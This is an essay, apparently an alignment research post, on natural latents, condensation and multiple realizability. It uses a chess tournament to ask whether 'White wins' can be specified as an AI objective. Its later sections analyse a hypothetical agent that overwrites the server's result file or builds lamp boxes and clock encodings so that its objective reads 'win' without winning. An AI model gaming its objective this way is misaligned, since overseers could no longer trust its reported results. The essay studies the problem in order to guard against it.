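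The median is redundant but doesn't mediate, so it isn't a natural latent. If Carol knows only that most of the flips in the first batch were heads, she should expect about 750 heads in the second. If she then learns that the first batch had 900 heads, she should expect about 900.

The example also depends on grouping the flips into batches. A single flip is poor evidence about the median, so the median would not be redundant if each of the 2,000 flips were a separate observable. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping in general, because their error bounds get worse as the number of observables grows.

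### When does a natural latent exist?

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. If an exact one exists, then f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, so there is some quantity that the two observables never disagree about. They must also be independent once you know that quantity. Conversely, any quantity like this is a natural latent. Here is a simple case, with the probability of each combination of values:

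| | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 2 | X₂ = 3 | X₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X₁ = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The natural latent is whether the numbers are low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Either observable reveals this, and they share no other information. If there were a one-in-a-million chance of seeing X₁ = 1 together with X₂ = 4, the observables could disagree about whether the numbers were low. No exact natural latent would then exist, although low versus high would still be an excellent approximate one.

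In other cases even the approximation is poor. Suppose two fair bits, X₁ and X₂, agree nine times out of ten. A constant latent is perfectly redundant, but it leaves the 0.53 bits of mutual information between them unexplained. A latent that copies X₁ mediates perfectly, but someone who sees only X₂ has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Whether a chess position does better than this depends partly on which physical things we choose as observables.

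### Latents that nobody can read exactly

Carol can't determine the coin's bias to ten decimal places from either batch of flips, so the bias is not redundant in the sense used so far. Yet the two batches contain much the same information about it. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier paper, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, allows for this by requiring only that any one observable give approximately the same information about the latent as all of them together. A latent that mediates is a *stochastic* natural latent if it meets this weaker condition, and a *deterministic* natural latent if you can read it off each observable.

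A reader of their work offered a homely example. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, the mirror tells you nothing more about your skin. And once you have looked at the mirror, your skin tells you almost nothing more about the temperature. But you still don't know the exact temperature. What you do know is whether it is one of the temperatures at which the mirror fogs, and this coarser variable is deterministic. (As another reader pointed out, the example works only if the mirror fogs at roughly the temperatures at which you don't get goose pimples, or the reverse.)

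For exact natural latents, you can always find a coarser variable like this. For example, adding random noise to the low-or-high label in the table above would produce a stochastic natural latent that nobody could read in full, and removing the noise would leave a deterministic one. The approximate case is much harder, and it matters in practice. Stochastic natural latents are relatively easy to look for in data, because you can search for three variables each of which mediates between the other two, but they support a weaker guarantee. In a draft from March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell promised only that Alice's latent would be a stochastic function of Bob's, meaning that Bob's latent fixes the probabilities of hers but not its value.

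In April 2025 they offered a $500 prize for a proof that an approximate stochastic natural latent implies an approximate deterministic one. In August they announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It depended on an operation called resampling. In the bathroom example, you would look at the mirror and then draw a temperature at random from those that the mirror's state makes likely. This new variable depends only on the mirror and the random draw. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* contained their argument that your skin is still nearly as informative about it, with an error at most nine times as large as before.

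Wentworth and Lorell first made the latent blank almost all the time, which reduces every error in the same proportion. They then approximated the Kullback–Leibler divergences with squared distances, which let them finish the argument with ordinary geometry. This approximation is accurate when the ratio of two probabilities is close to 1. But making the latent mostly blank reduces both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't move any closer to 1.

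Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen set out to improve the bound, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). After about 20 hours of work, they found the mistake, along with a case in which resampling multiplied the error by more than ten. Gillen was at first convinced that this was a rounding error. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases and dismissed them as rounding errors too. They soon found cases in which the error could grow without limit, and wrote that they were more than 80 per cent sure the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

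This turned out to be too pessimistic. The translation theorem never used the faulty step, since it requires deterministic redundancy from the start. The conjecture also still looked true. Harwood and Gillen searched for counterexamples by computer and found no case where the best deterministic latent had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

They couldn't prove it, though. In one approach, they tried to show that stochastic latents never do much better than two simple latents that are always available, the constant and the copy. A reader gave a counterexample. Let X₁ and X₂ be strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are an exact natural latent, but the constant and the copy each have an error of k bits.

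In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, which he had found after about a month of work with large language models. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, verified it. For any two observables with finitely many values, and any latent Λ, there is a deterministic function Γ of the observables such that

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)]

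The left side is the total error of Γ as a deterministic natural latent, and the bracket is the total error of Λ as a stochastic one. The constant C was originally 1771. Other contributors soon reduced it to 698 and then to 96, and it can't go below about 1.95. One of them also extended the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number.

The theorem is harder to use when the constant C is large. To guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error of 0.1 bits, you would need a stochastic one with an error of less than 0.00006 bits if C is 1771, or about 0.001 bits if C is 96. If the true constant is close to 2, as the experiments suggest, 0.05 bits would be enough. The proof also gives little idea of why the result is true, because Lorell didn't write it out in prose. He hopes a tighter bound will come with a simpler proof.

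The theorem has to compare total errors because there isn't always a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and has nearly as small a redundancy error. One counterexample uses two bits, X₁ and X₂, that usually agree, and a stochastic latent that reveals X₁ one time in a thousand and is otherwise blank. A constant latent mediates very slightly worse than this one, so it doesn't qualify. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error at least a thousand times as large as the stochastic latent's.

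### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but concepts usually come in systems. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation describes how to choose a whole system of latent variables at once. In *Condensation*, Abram Demski explains it with the example of an information desk. Each visitor brings one or more questions from a known list, and the clerk answers them from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it is relevant to. The clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched.

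Suppose a library has one notebook on fluid mechanics and another on population dynamics, and both subjects need differential equations. If each notebook explained these separately, the clerk would have to carry the same material twice for a visitor who asked about both subjects. A third notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, would be better. Compression alone gives no incentive to organize the library this way, because the shortest encoding of the whole library might be an unreadable jumble that the clerk would have to decode in full before answering any question.

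In the mathematical version, the questions become the given variables and the notebooks become latent variables. The score for each set of questions is the total entropy of the latents that the clerk fetches, counting for each latent only what it adds to those with more tags. The score is never less than the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if its score equals that minimum for every set of questions. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same given variables approximately correspond.

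The correspondence sometimes holds only between groups of latents. In March 2026, researchers who compared the two theories explained that, for perfect condensations, you have to group each latent with all the latents above it, meaning those that have all its tags and more. Each group is then a function of the matching group in the other system. The researchers also proved that any natural latent yields a condensation with at most twice the error, which makes the agreement between two natural latents a special case of Eisenstat's result.

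Conversely, a good condensation lets you build a natural latent over any group of the given variables by collecting the latents that contribute to more than one of them. But in general you need all but one of the group's variables to recover this natural latent. Each variable alone is enough only if almost nothing is shared by some members of the group but not others. For example, if points on a page form four clusters arranged in two pairs, condensation has separate latents for the centre of each cluster and the centre of each pair, whereas the theory of natural latents offers one undivided variable for any group of points you choose.

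Demski is enthusiastic about the theory but lists several limits. Some sets of variables have no good condensation, even approximately. The clerk can do unlimited calculation, which no real mind can. The rule that the clerk must fetch every tagged notebook seems artificial, although the results depend on it. Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective, because it suggests one correct way to represent the world, and would prefer an account of what agents happen to have in common. Demski notes that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't yet reflect this preference, because it too picks out one correct set of latents when a perfect condensation exists.

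### Objections

Both theories start with a list of variables that the agents already share. Three researchers who reviewed Wentworth's programme in 2023 thought this was a serious weakness, because merely changing how a system is described can create or destroy redundancy. If two particles on a line are always on the same side of its midpoint, the position of either one tells you which side they are on, so this fact is redundant. If you instead describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, only the centre of mass tells you the side, so the fact is no longer redundant.

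Wentworth replied that the structure of the universe strongly favours some descriptions. He argued that because causes act locally, it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space. A reviewer answered that physicists routinely describe large numbers of particles by their centre of mass and relative positions, and that this seems reasonable. The theorem probably can't settle this, because it assumes that the agents agree on the observables. That assumption may be harmless for two agents with similar senses, but an agent with very different sensors might divide up the world differently.

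The reviewers also objected that having information is not the same as being able to use it. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent were Alice's scrambled by such a function, it would still determine hers exactly, but nobody could feasibly recover hers from it. Wentworth agreed entirely and said he was already working on how minds represent abstractions. The later translation theorem has the same gap because conditional entropy doesn't measure how hard a calculation is, so a concept can be available in the theorem's sense even when an agent could not compute it in practice.

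They also objected that the theorems of the time described what happens in an infinite limit, such as which information survives at an infinite distance. A gear's rotation speed is useful to someone standing next to it, but that information is lost in noise long before it reaches another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this objection too, and later said that the finite case had been harder than he expected. The objection is much weaker now, because the 2025 theorems deal with two finite observables and give the error in bits.

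The reviewers were also troubled that the programme had produced no major experiment almost two years after Wentworth announced it, though its original purpose was to test the hypothesis. Wentworth said that he had run some small experiments on image-recognition networks, and that he was trying to find the right theory quickly, not to persuade others.

A related complaint is that few people have worked out what the theory implies for particular concepts. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 essay by someone learning the theory, observes that Wentworth and Lorell repeatedly use gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins as examples. They rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness, although human values are a large part of why people want such a theory. The essay also criticizes the loose reasoning that connects the mathematics to the examples, and proposes to work carefully through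 a list of concepts ranging from balls and oranges, through a particular dog called Fido, to monogamy and consciousness.

The replies mostly added to the list. One reader proposed honesty, and asked whether a person who sets a poisoned trap for ants is being dishonest. Another pointed out that dogs tend to sort objects by size and texture while people sort by shape, which suggests that useful concepts depend on an agent's goals. The author agreed that different senses and experiences will produce different concepts, but still hopes that some are so useful that nearly every agent will acquire them.

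The hardest cases may be concepts that have little to do with what a thing is made of. A reader of the 2023 review asked about the number three. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water are on the floor, you can't learn that there are three things by examining the rug. You could perhaps take whole collections as the observables, but then someone has to say which collections. Similarly, a reader of the 2026 essay doubted that "chair" is a natural abstraction. Stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats differ a great deal physically, but one person can sit on each of them. The pawns in Haugeland's ornamental chess set likewise have nothing in common except how they move.

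## Does a board position or a score meet the conditions for a natural latent?

Neither mediation nor redundancy requires the parts of a system to resemble one another, and the functions that read the latent off each part can be completely different. A win for White might therefore qualify as a natural latent as easily as a temperature does, even though it may be recorded in wood, ink, magnetic patches on a disk and the lit segments of a display, which have little in common physically. A small calculation, which is the author's own and does not come from Wentworth and Lorell, shows how well it qualifies.

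### A result and its copies

Let L be the result of the game, and suppose White either wins or loses with equal probability. Each of the four carriers shows the correct result with probability 0.999. The errors are independent, so a slip on a scoresheet doesn't make a fault in the display more likely.

Mediation then holds exactly. Before you know the result, the scoresheets are excellent evidence about the display. Once you know that White won, you can only learn whether the scoresheets or the display contain an error, and because the errors are independent, checking one doesn't help you predict whether the other is wrong.

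Redundancy holds approximately. After reading one carrier, X₁, your remaining uncertainty about L is

H(L | X₁) = 0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits

Without reading anything, it would be one bit. The error is about a fifth of the 0.058 bits in the coin example.

The error in meeting the conditions can't fall to zero while the physical encodings sometimes disagree. *Two Classical Answers to “What do Two Variables Share?”* (2026), an essay that connects natural latents to older information theory, explains why. In 1973 Gács and Körner defined what two variables share as the largest quantity that two observers, each seeing one variable, can both compute with certainty. In 1975 Wyner defined it as the simplest variable that, once it is known, makes the two independent. In the essay's example, one observer sees a fair bit and the other sees a copy, except that a random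 bit replaces the copy 1 per cent of the time. The mutual information is still 0.955 bits, but the Gács–Körner quantity drops from one bit to zero, because the observers can no longer compute anything informative from their own bits that is certain to match.

For two carriers of the chess result, the Gács–Körner quantity is also zero. Their mutual information is 0.979 bits, and Wyner's simplest mediator, which is L itself, contains 0.998 bits of information about them. L is therefore very nearly what the two carriers share.

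Many other quantities in the hall meet the conditions much less closely. Suppose two cameras each estimate how many millimetres a knight stands from the edge of the board, and their estimates follow bell curves. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), a sequel to the same essay, shows that if a latent explains all the agreement between two such measurements, each measurement alone lacks some information about the latent that the other would add. This missing information grows towards half a bit as the measurements become more alike, and vanishes only when they are identical. You can reduce it by leaving some of the agreement unexplained, but for closely matched measurements the best compromise still has errors of about a fifth of a bit.

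If the cameras report the knight's square instead, they will nearly always agree exactly. Haugeland's poker chips have the same advantage over coloured sand. The sequel's author suspects that this is partly why minds and other systems use discrete symbols, as in language and the genetic code.

### Which position do the carriers share?

The board position is a less clear case than the result, because the natural latent depends on which carriers you compare. White's and Black's scoresheets both list every move, so you can work out the current position from either. But the position doesn't mediate between them, because many sequences of moves lead to the same position. Even if you know the position, you can still learn from White's scoresheet what Black wrote for move three. The natural latent over the two scoresheets is the whole history of the game.

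The board and a scoresheet share only the arrangement of the pieces, because the board keeps no history. Other pairs give other answers:

| Carriers compared | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| White's scoresheet and Black's | all the moves so far |
| The board and either scoresheet | the arrangement of the pieces |
| Two files in Forsyth–Edwards Notation | the position and two move counters |
| The board after checkmate and the display | the result |

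The right-hand column does not include the position as the FIDE Laws define it, with castling rights but without move counters. You can calculate that position from the history, but the same is true of countless other things. An agent told to care about "whatever these carriers share" would end up with something close to the position that the rules define, but not identical to it.

### When the agent can edit the file

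Now suppose the agent can write to the server. With probability q, it overwrites the file with "win", whatever happened on the board. Let F be the result recorded in the file. We ignore copying errors to keep the numbers simple.

If the file says "loss", White lost. If it says "win", White may have won, or the agent may have overwritten a loss, and the probability of a loss is q/(1 + q). The file says "win" with probability (1 + q)/2, so

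H(L | F) = (1 + q)/2 × h(q/(1 + q))

where h(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p.

| Probability of overwriting, q | Uncertainty about L after reading the file |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.04 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.24 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.69 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit |

Even a 1 per cent chance of overwriting does more damage than the accidental copying errors did. When q is 1, the file always contains "win", so it carries no information about the actual result.

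The redundancy condition fails, but L still mediates between the file and the board. The agent overwrites the file at random, so once you know who won, you learn nothing more about the board from the file.

Suppose also that the display shows whatever the file says. You can read F off either of them. F also mediates between them, just as X₁ did when Bob used it as his latent. So F is a natural latent over the file and the display. L is still one over the board and the scoresheets, which the agent hasn't touched. When q is one half, the errors are:

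| | Over the board and scoresheets | Over the file and display |
|---|---|---|
| L, the result on the board | mediation 0, redundancy 0 | mediation 0.50, redundancy 0.69 |
| F, what the file says | mediation 0.69, redundancy 0.50 | mediation 0, redundancy 0 |

L doesn't mediate between the file and the display because, when White has lost, the file is equally likely to say "win" or "loss" and the display always matches it. (If q is 1, F never varies. It still meets both conditions, but only in the way that any constant would.)

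No exact, informative natural latent covers all four carriers. The file can contain "win" when the board is a win, and either "win" or "loss" when the board is a loss. If a function of the board and a function of the file must agree in all three cases, both must be constant. A constant doesn't explain the 0.31 bits of information the board gives about the file.

This conflict does not arise before the agent acts, when q is zero. L and F then differ only through copying errors, and both are good approximate natural latents over all four carriers. With the original error rate of 0.001, F has a mediation error of about 0.007 bits over the board and scoresheets and a redundancy error of about 0.021 bits. A designer who studied a thousand honest games and told the agent to maximise the natural latent found in them would not have specified which of L and F to maximise. The instruction would also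 leave open which value to aim for, because naturality fixes a latent only up to a change of labels, and "win" and "loss" are labels.

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner complains that there are too many natural abstractions. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that they are not all equally natural, and that an abstraction is more natural if the learning algorithms that work well in our universe strongly favour it. But by this standard, the wrong variable could easily rank as more natural here. An agent with server access can read F from a few characters of text, but to read L from the board, it has to recognise carved pieces in an image and know the rules of checkmate.

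### Predictions that depend on the agent's plans

The translation theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions. A designer who expects no tampering thinks there is about one chance in 2,000 that White will lose and the file will say "win". An agent that plans to overwrite the file half the time puts the chance at one in four. More data from past games wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it comes from the agent's own plans.

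The designer and the agent still agree about the board and the scoresheets, which is all the agreement the theorem requires to apply to those two carriers. If the agent's latents explain the connection between them, L is a function of those latents. An agent that edits the file can know that White lost, because it has the designer's concept but pursues a different one.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), an essay from Wentworth's research programme, shows that two agents who nearly agree can have very different natural latents. In its example, two strings each contain a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the second string copies the first, and assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion, to their being independent. The other agent reverses these probabilities. About 50 bits of evidence would move either agent to the other's view,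 but the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits and the second's is empty.

The tournament is a small example of this. An honest server copies the result, but the contents of a server that the agent always overwrites are independent of the result.

Several readers of the essay doubted that this was a defect. One argued that a small amount of evidence can rightly change how we divide up the world, as when a short paper reports an experiment that decides between two theories of the brain. The same reader suggested comparing models by whether they recommend the same actions, which would mean taking interventions into account. Another thought that a realistic agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each of two incompatible hypotheses and assign probabilities to the hypotheses, rather than derive one latent from a blend of them. This seems a sensible way to model the tournament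 hall, where the hypotheses differ on whether the file tracks the game.

According to a theorem in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024), a latent that stays natural when the proportions of a mixture change is natural over each of its ingredients. This makes it possible to test latents against both hypotheses at once. The hall is a mixture of honest and overwritten games, and q is the proportion of overwritten ones. L stops being natural over the board and the file as q rises, so it fails the test for that pair. But L over the board and scoresheets passes for every q, and so does F over the file and display. A designer can learn from the test not to rely on the file as evidence of L, but not whether to choose L or F as a goal.

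### Are scores like chairs?

The reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* who doubted that "chair" is a natural abstraction worried that being suitable for sitting on unites things in a different way from whatever unites dogs or gases. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between functional kinds and natural kinds. *Natural kinds and concepts* describes two accounts of natural kinds. For Jerry Fodor, they are the kinds that appear in laws of nature. For Hilary Putnam, they are kinds whose members share an internal structure that causes their typical properties, as the structure of the oxygen atom explains how oxygen reacts. Philosophers generally don't count functional kinds as natural kinds, because things that share a function can have very different structures.

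The class of all records of a White win is certainly a functional kind, since nothing in the chemistry of ink makes "1–0" mean that White won. L is instead the result of one particular game, and the carriers of that result vary together despite their different structures. You can learn what the display probably shows by examining the scoresheets, but you learn little about a particular aeroplane seat by examining a stool. So the objection is much stronger against "winning record" as a general concept than against the result of this game.

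The game's result does depend on use in another way, because its carriers agree only because people keep copying the result from one to another. Two chunks of gas in contact, by contrast, reach the same temperature without anyone's help. If a technician rewires the display to show the time, it no longer carries L, though its lights and circuits are the same. An agent that can interfere with the copying can therefore change which variable is natural over these objects without touching the game.

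*Abstractions are not Natural* goes further and argues that concepts depend on goals. The essay imagines two systems that can change the colours of pixels in a six-by-six grid. One gets points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other gets points for a white rim around a black square. They have the same sensors and memory limits, but the essay predicts that only the first will develop the concept "top half" and only the second will develop "middle square". A commenter replied that if both systems played on the same grid, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

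This is a good reply, and it applies to chess. An agent with no interest in the game may still need to know who won to predict who will be smiling at dinner. But it may also want to predict who will receive the prize money, and if the organisers pay out according to the server file, F predicts that better than L does. The need to predict other people therefore gives the agent a reason to learn both variables.

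### Adding more carriers

The best reply on behalf of L is to consider many carriers at once, so that altering one record isn't enough. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents: The Math* uses a weaker redundancy condition that suits this idea. You must be able to leave out any one part without losing information about the latent, but you needn't be able to recover the latent from each part alone.

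The file and the display count as one part, since one copies the other, and the board, White's scoresheet and Black's scoresheet are three more. Whatever q is, you can leave out any one of these four parts and still have at least two honest carriers. Even with copying errors, two honest carriers leave only about 0.002 bits of uncertainty about L. L also mediates between all four parts, so it is a natural latent in the weaker sense. F is not, because if you leave out the file and display, you can tell from the other carriers who won but not whether the agent overwrote a loss. When q is one half, this leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about F.

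By this test, the hall as a whole supports the real result. The agent would have to corrupt three of the four parts to make L fail.

More carriers can also help a reader who doesn't know which ones the agent has overwritten. Suppose the agent tries to write "win" on every carrier, and each attempt independently succeeds half the time. A single surviving "loss" proves that White lost. The reader's uncertainty about L is 0.69 bits with one carrier, as before, 0.17 bits with four, and 0.006 bits with ten.

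These figures depend heavily on the attempts being independent. If the agent edits every networked copy with one program that either works everywhere or fails everywhere, ten copies are no better than one. The players' scoresheets help because they are on paper and held by different people.

The number of carriers can also favour the wrong variable. If chess websites, databases and newspapers all take the result from the server, F has thousands of carriers, while L has only the board and two scoresheets. Treating all the copies of the file as one part would correct for this, but the designer would have to know which records came from which source. Honest games provide very little evidence about that, because nearly all their records agree.

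## Does an encoding that the agent invents count as the same position?

A designer can study the board, the scoresheets, the computer file and the display before the tournament. But an agent that can build things may add an encoding that nobody has studied. Suppose White is a rook down, and the agent builds a box with three lamps, which are currently on, off and on. If any physical encoding of a win in this game satisfies the agent's objective, the designer has to decide whether the box encodes one.

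The encodings of a win may have no physical feature in common that you could inspect the box for. In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) argued that many kinds of thing have no such common feature, and gave money as an example. Every monetary exchange is a physical event, but some involve strings of wampum, some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. A physical description of them all would be a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". Economists can still find laws about monetary exchanges, but it would be an accident "on a cosmic scale" if that list matched a kind that appears in the laws of physics.

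The list also has no natural end, because an economic law has to hold for currencies that people could adopt as well as for those they have. Fodor imagines an immortal "econophysicist" who waits until history is over and then finds a physical description that fits every exchange that took place. Even that description might not fit exchanges that could have happened but didn't. The chess designer has a harder problem, because the agent can build new encodings after the designer has written the list.

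Chess positions are also very easy to represent physically. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so anything with about 237 stable on-off settings can represent any arrangement of the board, and two lamps are enough to represent the result of a game.

### What the known encodings can teach

The designer could train a recogniser on examples instead of writing a list. People label ten thousand photographs of boards and server files as "win" or "not a win", and the agent's objective is to make the trained recogniser output "win". The designer hopes that the recogniser will also correctly classify positions encoded in lamps.

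*Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) gives a reason to doubt this. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, but every piece turns out to have been jadeite. These samples are good evidence that jadeite is green, but they are no evidence about nephrite's colour. Philosophers call a generalisation *projectible* if each case that fits it gives us some reason to expect the next case to fit. Kim argues that "jade is green" is not projectible, because "jade" joins two unlike kinds.

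*Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) explains the point with a medical example in which ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. Each of them also has "arthritis or lupus". If their records confirmed that ibuprofen helps people who have arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus, although nobody in the records had lupus.

A category defined with "or" can still support generalisation. Kim points out that every emerald is either African or non-African, yet we can learn about one group from the other because the stones are alike in the relevant way. He argues against the idea of a general science of the mind. If different physical states realise pain in humans and in Martians, a law about pain that holds because of the wiring of human brains may fail for Martians, so the two species would need separate theories.

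Similarly, if a recogniser is right about 99.9 per cent of wooden boards, that is evidence of how well it will do on other wooden boards, but the designer needs some further reason to trust it about lamps.

Fodor replied that only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, whereas new realisers of pain are always possible. Block, who reports this reply, thinks it strengthens Kim's argument, because generalising over a list is even harder when anyone can extend it. Block's point seems right for chess too.

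McClamrock gives a better reply in *Emergence Unscathed*. Two things can differ physically and still share a more abstract causal structure, and a science can classify them by that structure. Astronomers who predict orbits use a body's mass, position and motion, and ignore its chemistry and whether anything lives on it. McClamrock also notes that a variable in a running program may move from one memory location to another, or from memory to disk, and may be compressed along the way. It remains the same variable because of its role in the program. Kim would need to show that no such abstract classification is scientifically respectable, and the example of jade doesn't show that.

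Block thinks that some properties carry over and others don't. In Disney films teacups can think and talk, but a real teacup doesn't have enough structure to do either. The laws of nature limit how a thinking thing can be built, and evolution, learning and design push different things towards similar solutions. Pens work in many different ways, but you can be fairly confident that a new one won't dissolve in ink. Some military pilots in the Second World War felt pain from old dental work when they flew in unpressurised planes, but this seems to be a quirk of human nerves, so we have little reason to expect it in a creature built differently. Block concludes that whether something counts as a kind depends on which properties you want to predict, and is a matter of degree.

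This account fits the encodings people make. If the organisers buy a new electronic board, the designer can expect it to be readable and to change after every move, because its makers wanted an accurate record. But the agent designs its box to get the label "win". If it tries many designs and keeps one that the recogniser labels that way, the designer can expect the label but has no reason to expect the box to agree with the game. The laws of nature are little help here, because almost anything can hold three on–off settings.

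The designer can still open the box and look at the wiring. Sober (1999) points out in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* that physical details can explain something even when they differ from case to case. If different cigarettes contain different carcinogens, a chemist who identifies them still helps to explain why smokers get cancer. The wiring may likewise explain why these three lamps are on, off and on, but the designer would have to decide what counts as the right explanation.

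### A separate definition for each kind of device

Another option is to replace the one general definition with several local ones. The philosopher David Lewis suggested this in 1969, in a reply to Putnam's argument about pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used the example of a lottery. The statements "there is only one winning number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" seem to contradict one another until you add that 03 won this week and 61 won last week. Likewise, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs.

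Kim turns this into a formula. For a kind of structure S, a mental state M and a physical state P:

if x has structure S, then x is in state M if and only if x is in state P

Each kind of structure has its own line with its own P. A designer who lists the permitted encodings likewise writes a separate line for each one. If x is the tournament board, it encodes a win for White if and only if Black's king is in checkmate and the moves that led there were legal. If x is the server file, it encodes a win for White if and only if it reads "1–0".

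The list doesn't include the three-lamp box, so the box doesn't count. That suits a designer who wants to exclude encodings the agent invents. But the list would also exclude the organisers' new electronic board, which most people would accept as a way to play the same game.

Scientists do extend local definitions to new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is temperature, which is one quantity in a gas, a slightly different one in a solid and something else in a plasma. Even a vacuum can have a temperature. A test connects these cases, because two bodies left in contact reach the same temperature whatever they are made of. The lines about the board and the file need a similar connection before anyone can use them to work out a line for the box.

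Lewis also had to account for exceptions, such as a madman whose pain has unusual causes and effects. According to *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011), his answer was that someone is in pain if they are in the state that plays the role of pain in the "appropriate population". The choice of population depends partly on whether it is ours, since "pain" is our word, whether the individual belongs to it, whether the individual is unexceptional in it, and whether it is a natural kind such as a species.

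This might work for Martians, but it is risky when the agent can create the population itself. A single lamp box is unusual among chess records. However, if the agent builds ten thousand of them, each one is normal within that large group.

### Reading a won game off a clock

Suppose the designer accepts any device whose states match those of a won game. This is close to a standard definition of realisation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* explains that a brain realises an abstract theory if the brain's states are related to one another as the theory's states are. Two philosophers argued that such matches are far too easy to find.

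One was Putnam, whose earlier work had made multiple realizability famous. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary physical object realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine that has a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Suppose the machine's states run A, B, A, B. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because its surroundings keep affecting it, so over four minutes it passes through four different states, s₁ to s₄. Define "A" as "s₁ or s₃" and "B" as "s₂ or s₄". The rock has now gone through A, B, A, B. If you object that "s₁ or s₃" is an arbitrary list, Putnam can answer that wampum, dollar bills and cheques looked like one too. (The argument is for machines that take no input, whereas a chess game has an opponent.)

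The other was John Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). Searle said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because a wall has so many moving molecules that some pattern of their movement has the same structure as the program. He thought a stricter definition of computation might rule out the wall, but he mainly concluded that physics alone doesn't make anything a computer, because people have to assign the symbols.

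You can carry out Putnam's construction with an ordinary clock. One of the shortest wins for White takes seven moves, counting both players' moves, so it has eight positions:

| Clock reading | Position after |
|---|---|
| 3:00 | no moves yet |
| 3:01 | White pawn to e4 |
| 3:02 | Black pawn to e5 |
| 3:03 | White bishop to c4 |
| 3:04 | Black knight to c6 |
| 3:05 | White queen to h5 |
| 3:06 | Black knight to f6 |
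| 3:07 | White queen takes f7, checkmate |

This table is an encoding map in which the clock reading 3:07 represents a win for White. Eight readings can be paired with eight positions in 40,320 ways, one of which puts the game in the right order. The same method works for any won game with N positions and any device that passes through N distinct states.

Requiring a win in *this* game hardly helps, because the agent can invent an encoding under which the clock matches the tournament board exactly up to the present. It maps each past reading of the clock to the position on the board at that time, and the next few readings to a continuation in which Black blunders into checkmate.

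The lamp box shows the problem more simply. Three lamps have eight possible states. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to map those states to "win" or "loss", and exactly half of them, 128, map the present state to "win". An objective that requires only that some map make the box a win is therefore satisfied as soon as the box exists. The agent didn't even need to build the box, because three light switches already on the wall would also satisfy the objective.

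The number of labellings grows extremely fast with the number of pixels. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) counts the features of a picture made of a million pixels, each light or dark. The picture has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and each way of dividing them into two groups is a feature that the pixels determine, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) features. The same calculation for three pixels gives the 256 labellings.

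Every possible state of the world earns +1 under this objective, so the agent has no reason to prefer any action, including a good chess move. The dangerous objectives are slightly stricter, requiring the agent to create an encoding of a win by doing something much easier than beating its opponent.

Examples alone don't make the objective strict enough. Suppose the designer has checked five of the box's eight states and knows their correct labels. Eight labellings are still consistent with those five, and for each of the three unchecked states, four of the eight labellings assign "win". Choosing among them requires something besides the examples.

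### Requiring a simple map

Simplicity is one natural candidate. Lewis argues that the features of the world we can notice and name must be simple in some way, because we are finite. The simplicity may be hard to see. The Mandelbrot set, for instance, is endlessly intricate but comes from a very short formula.

Suppose we measure a map's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A chip that stores 20 bits has about a million states, so there are about 2 to the millionth power ways to label them. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ of these labellings have a program of 100 bits or less, so a limit of 100 bits would rule out nearly all of them.

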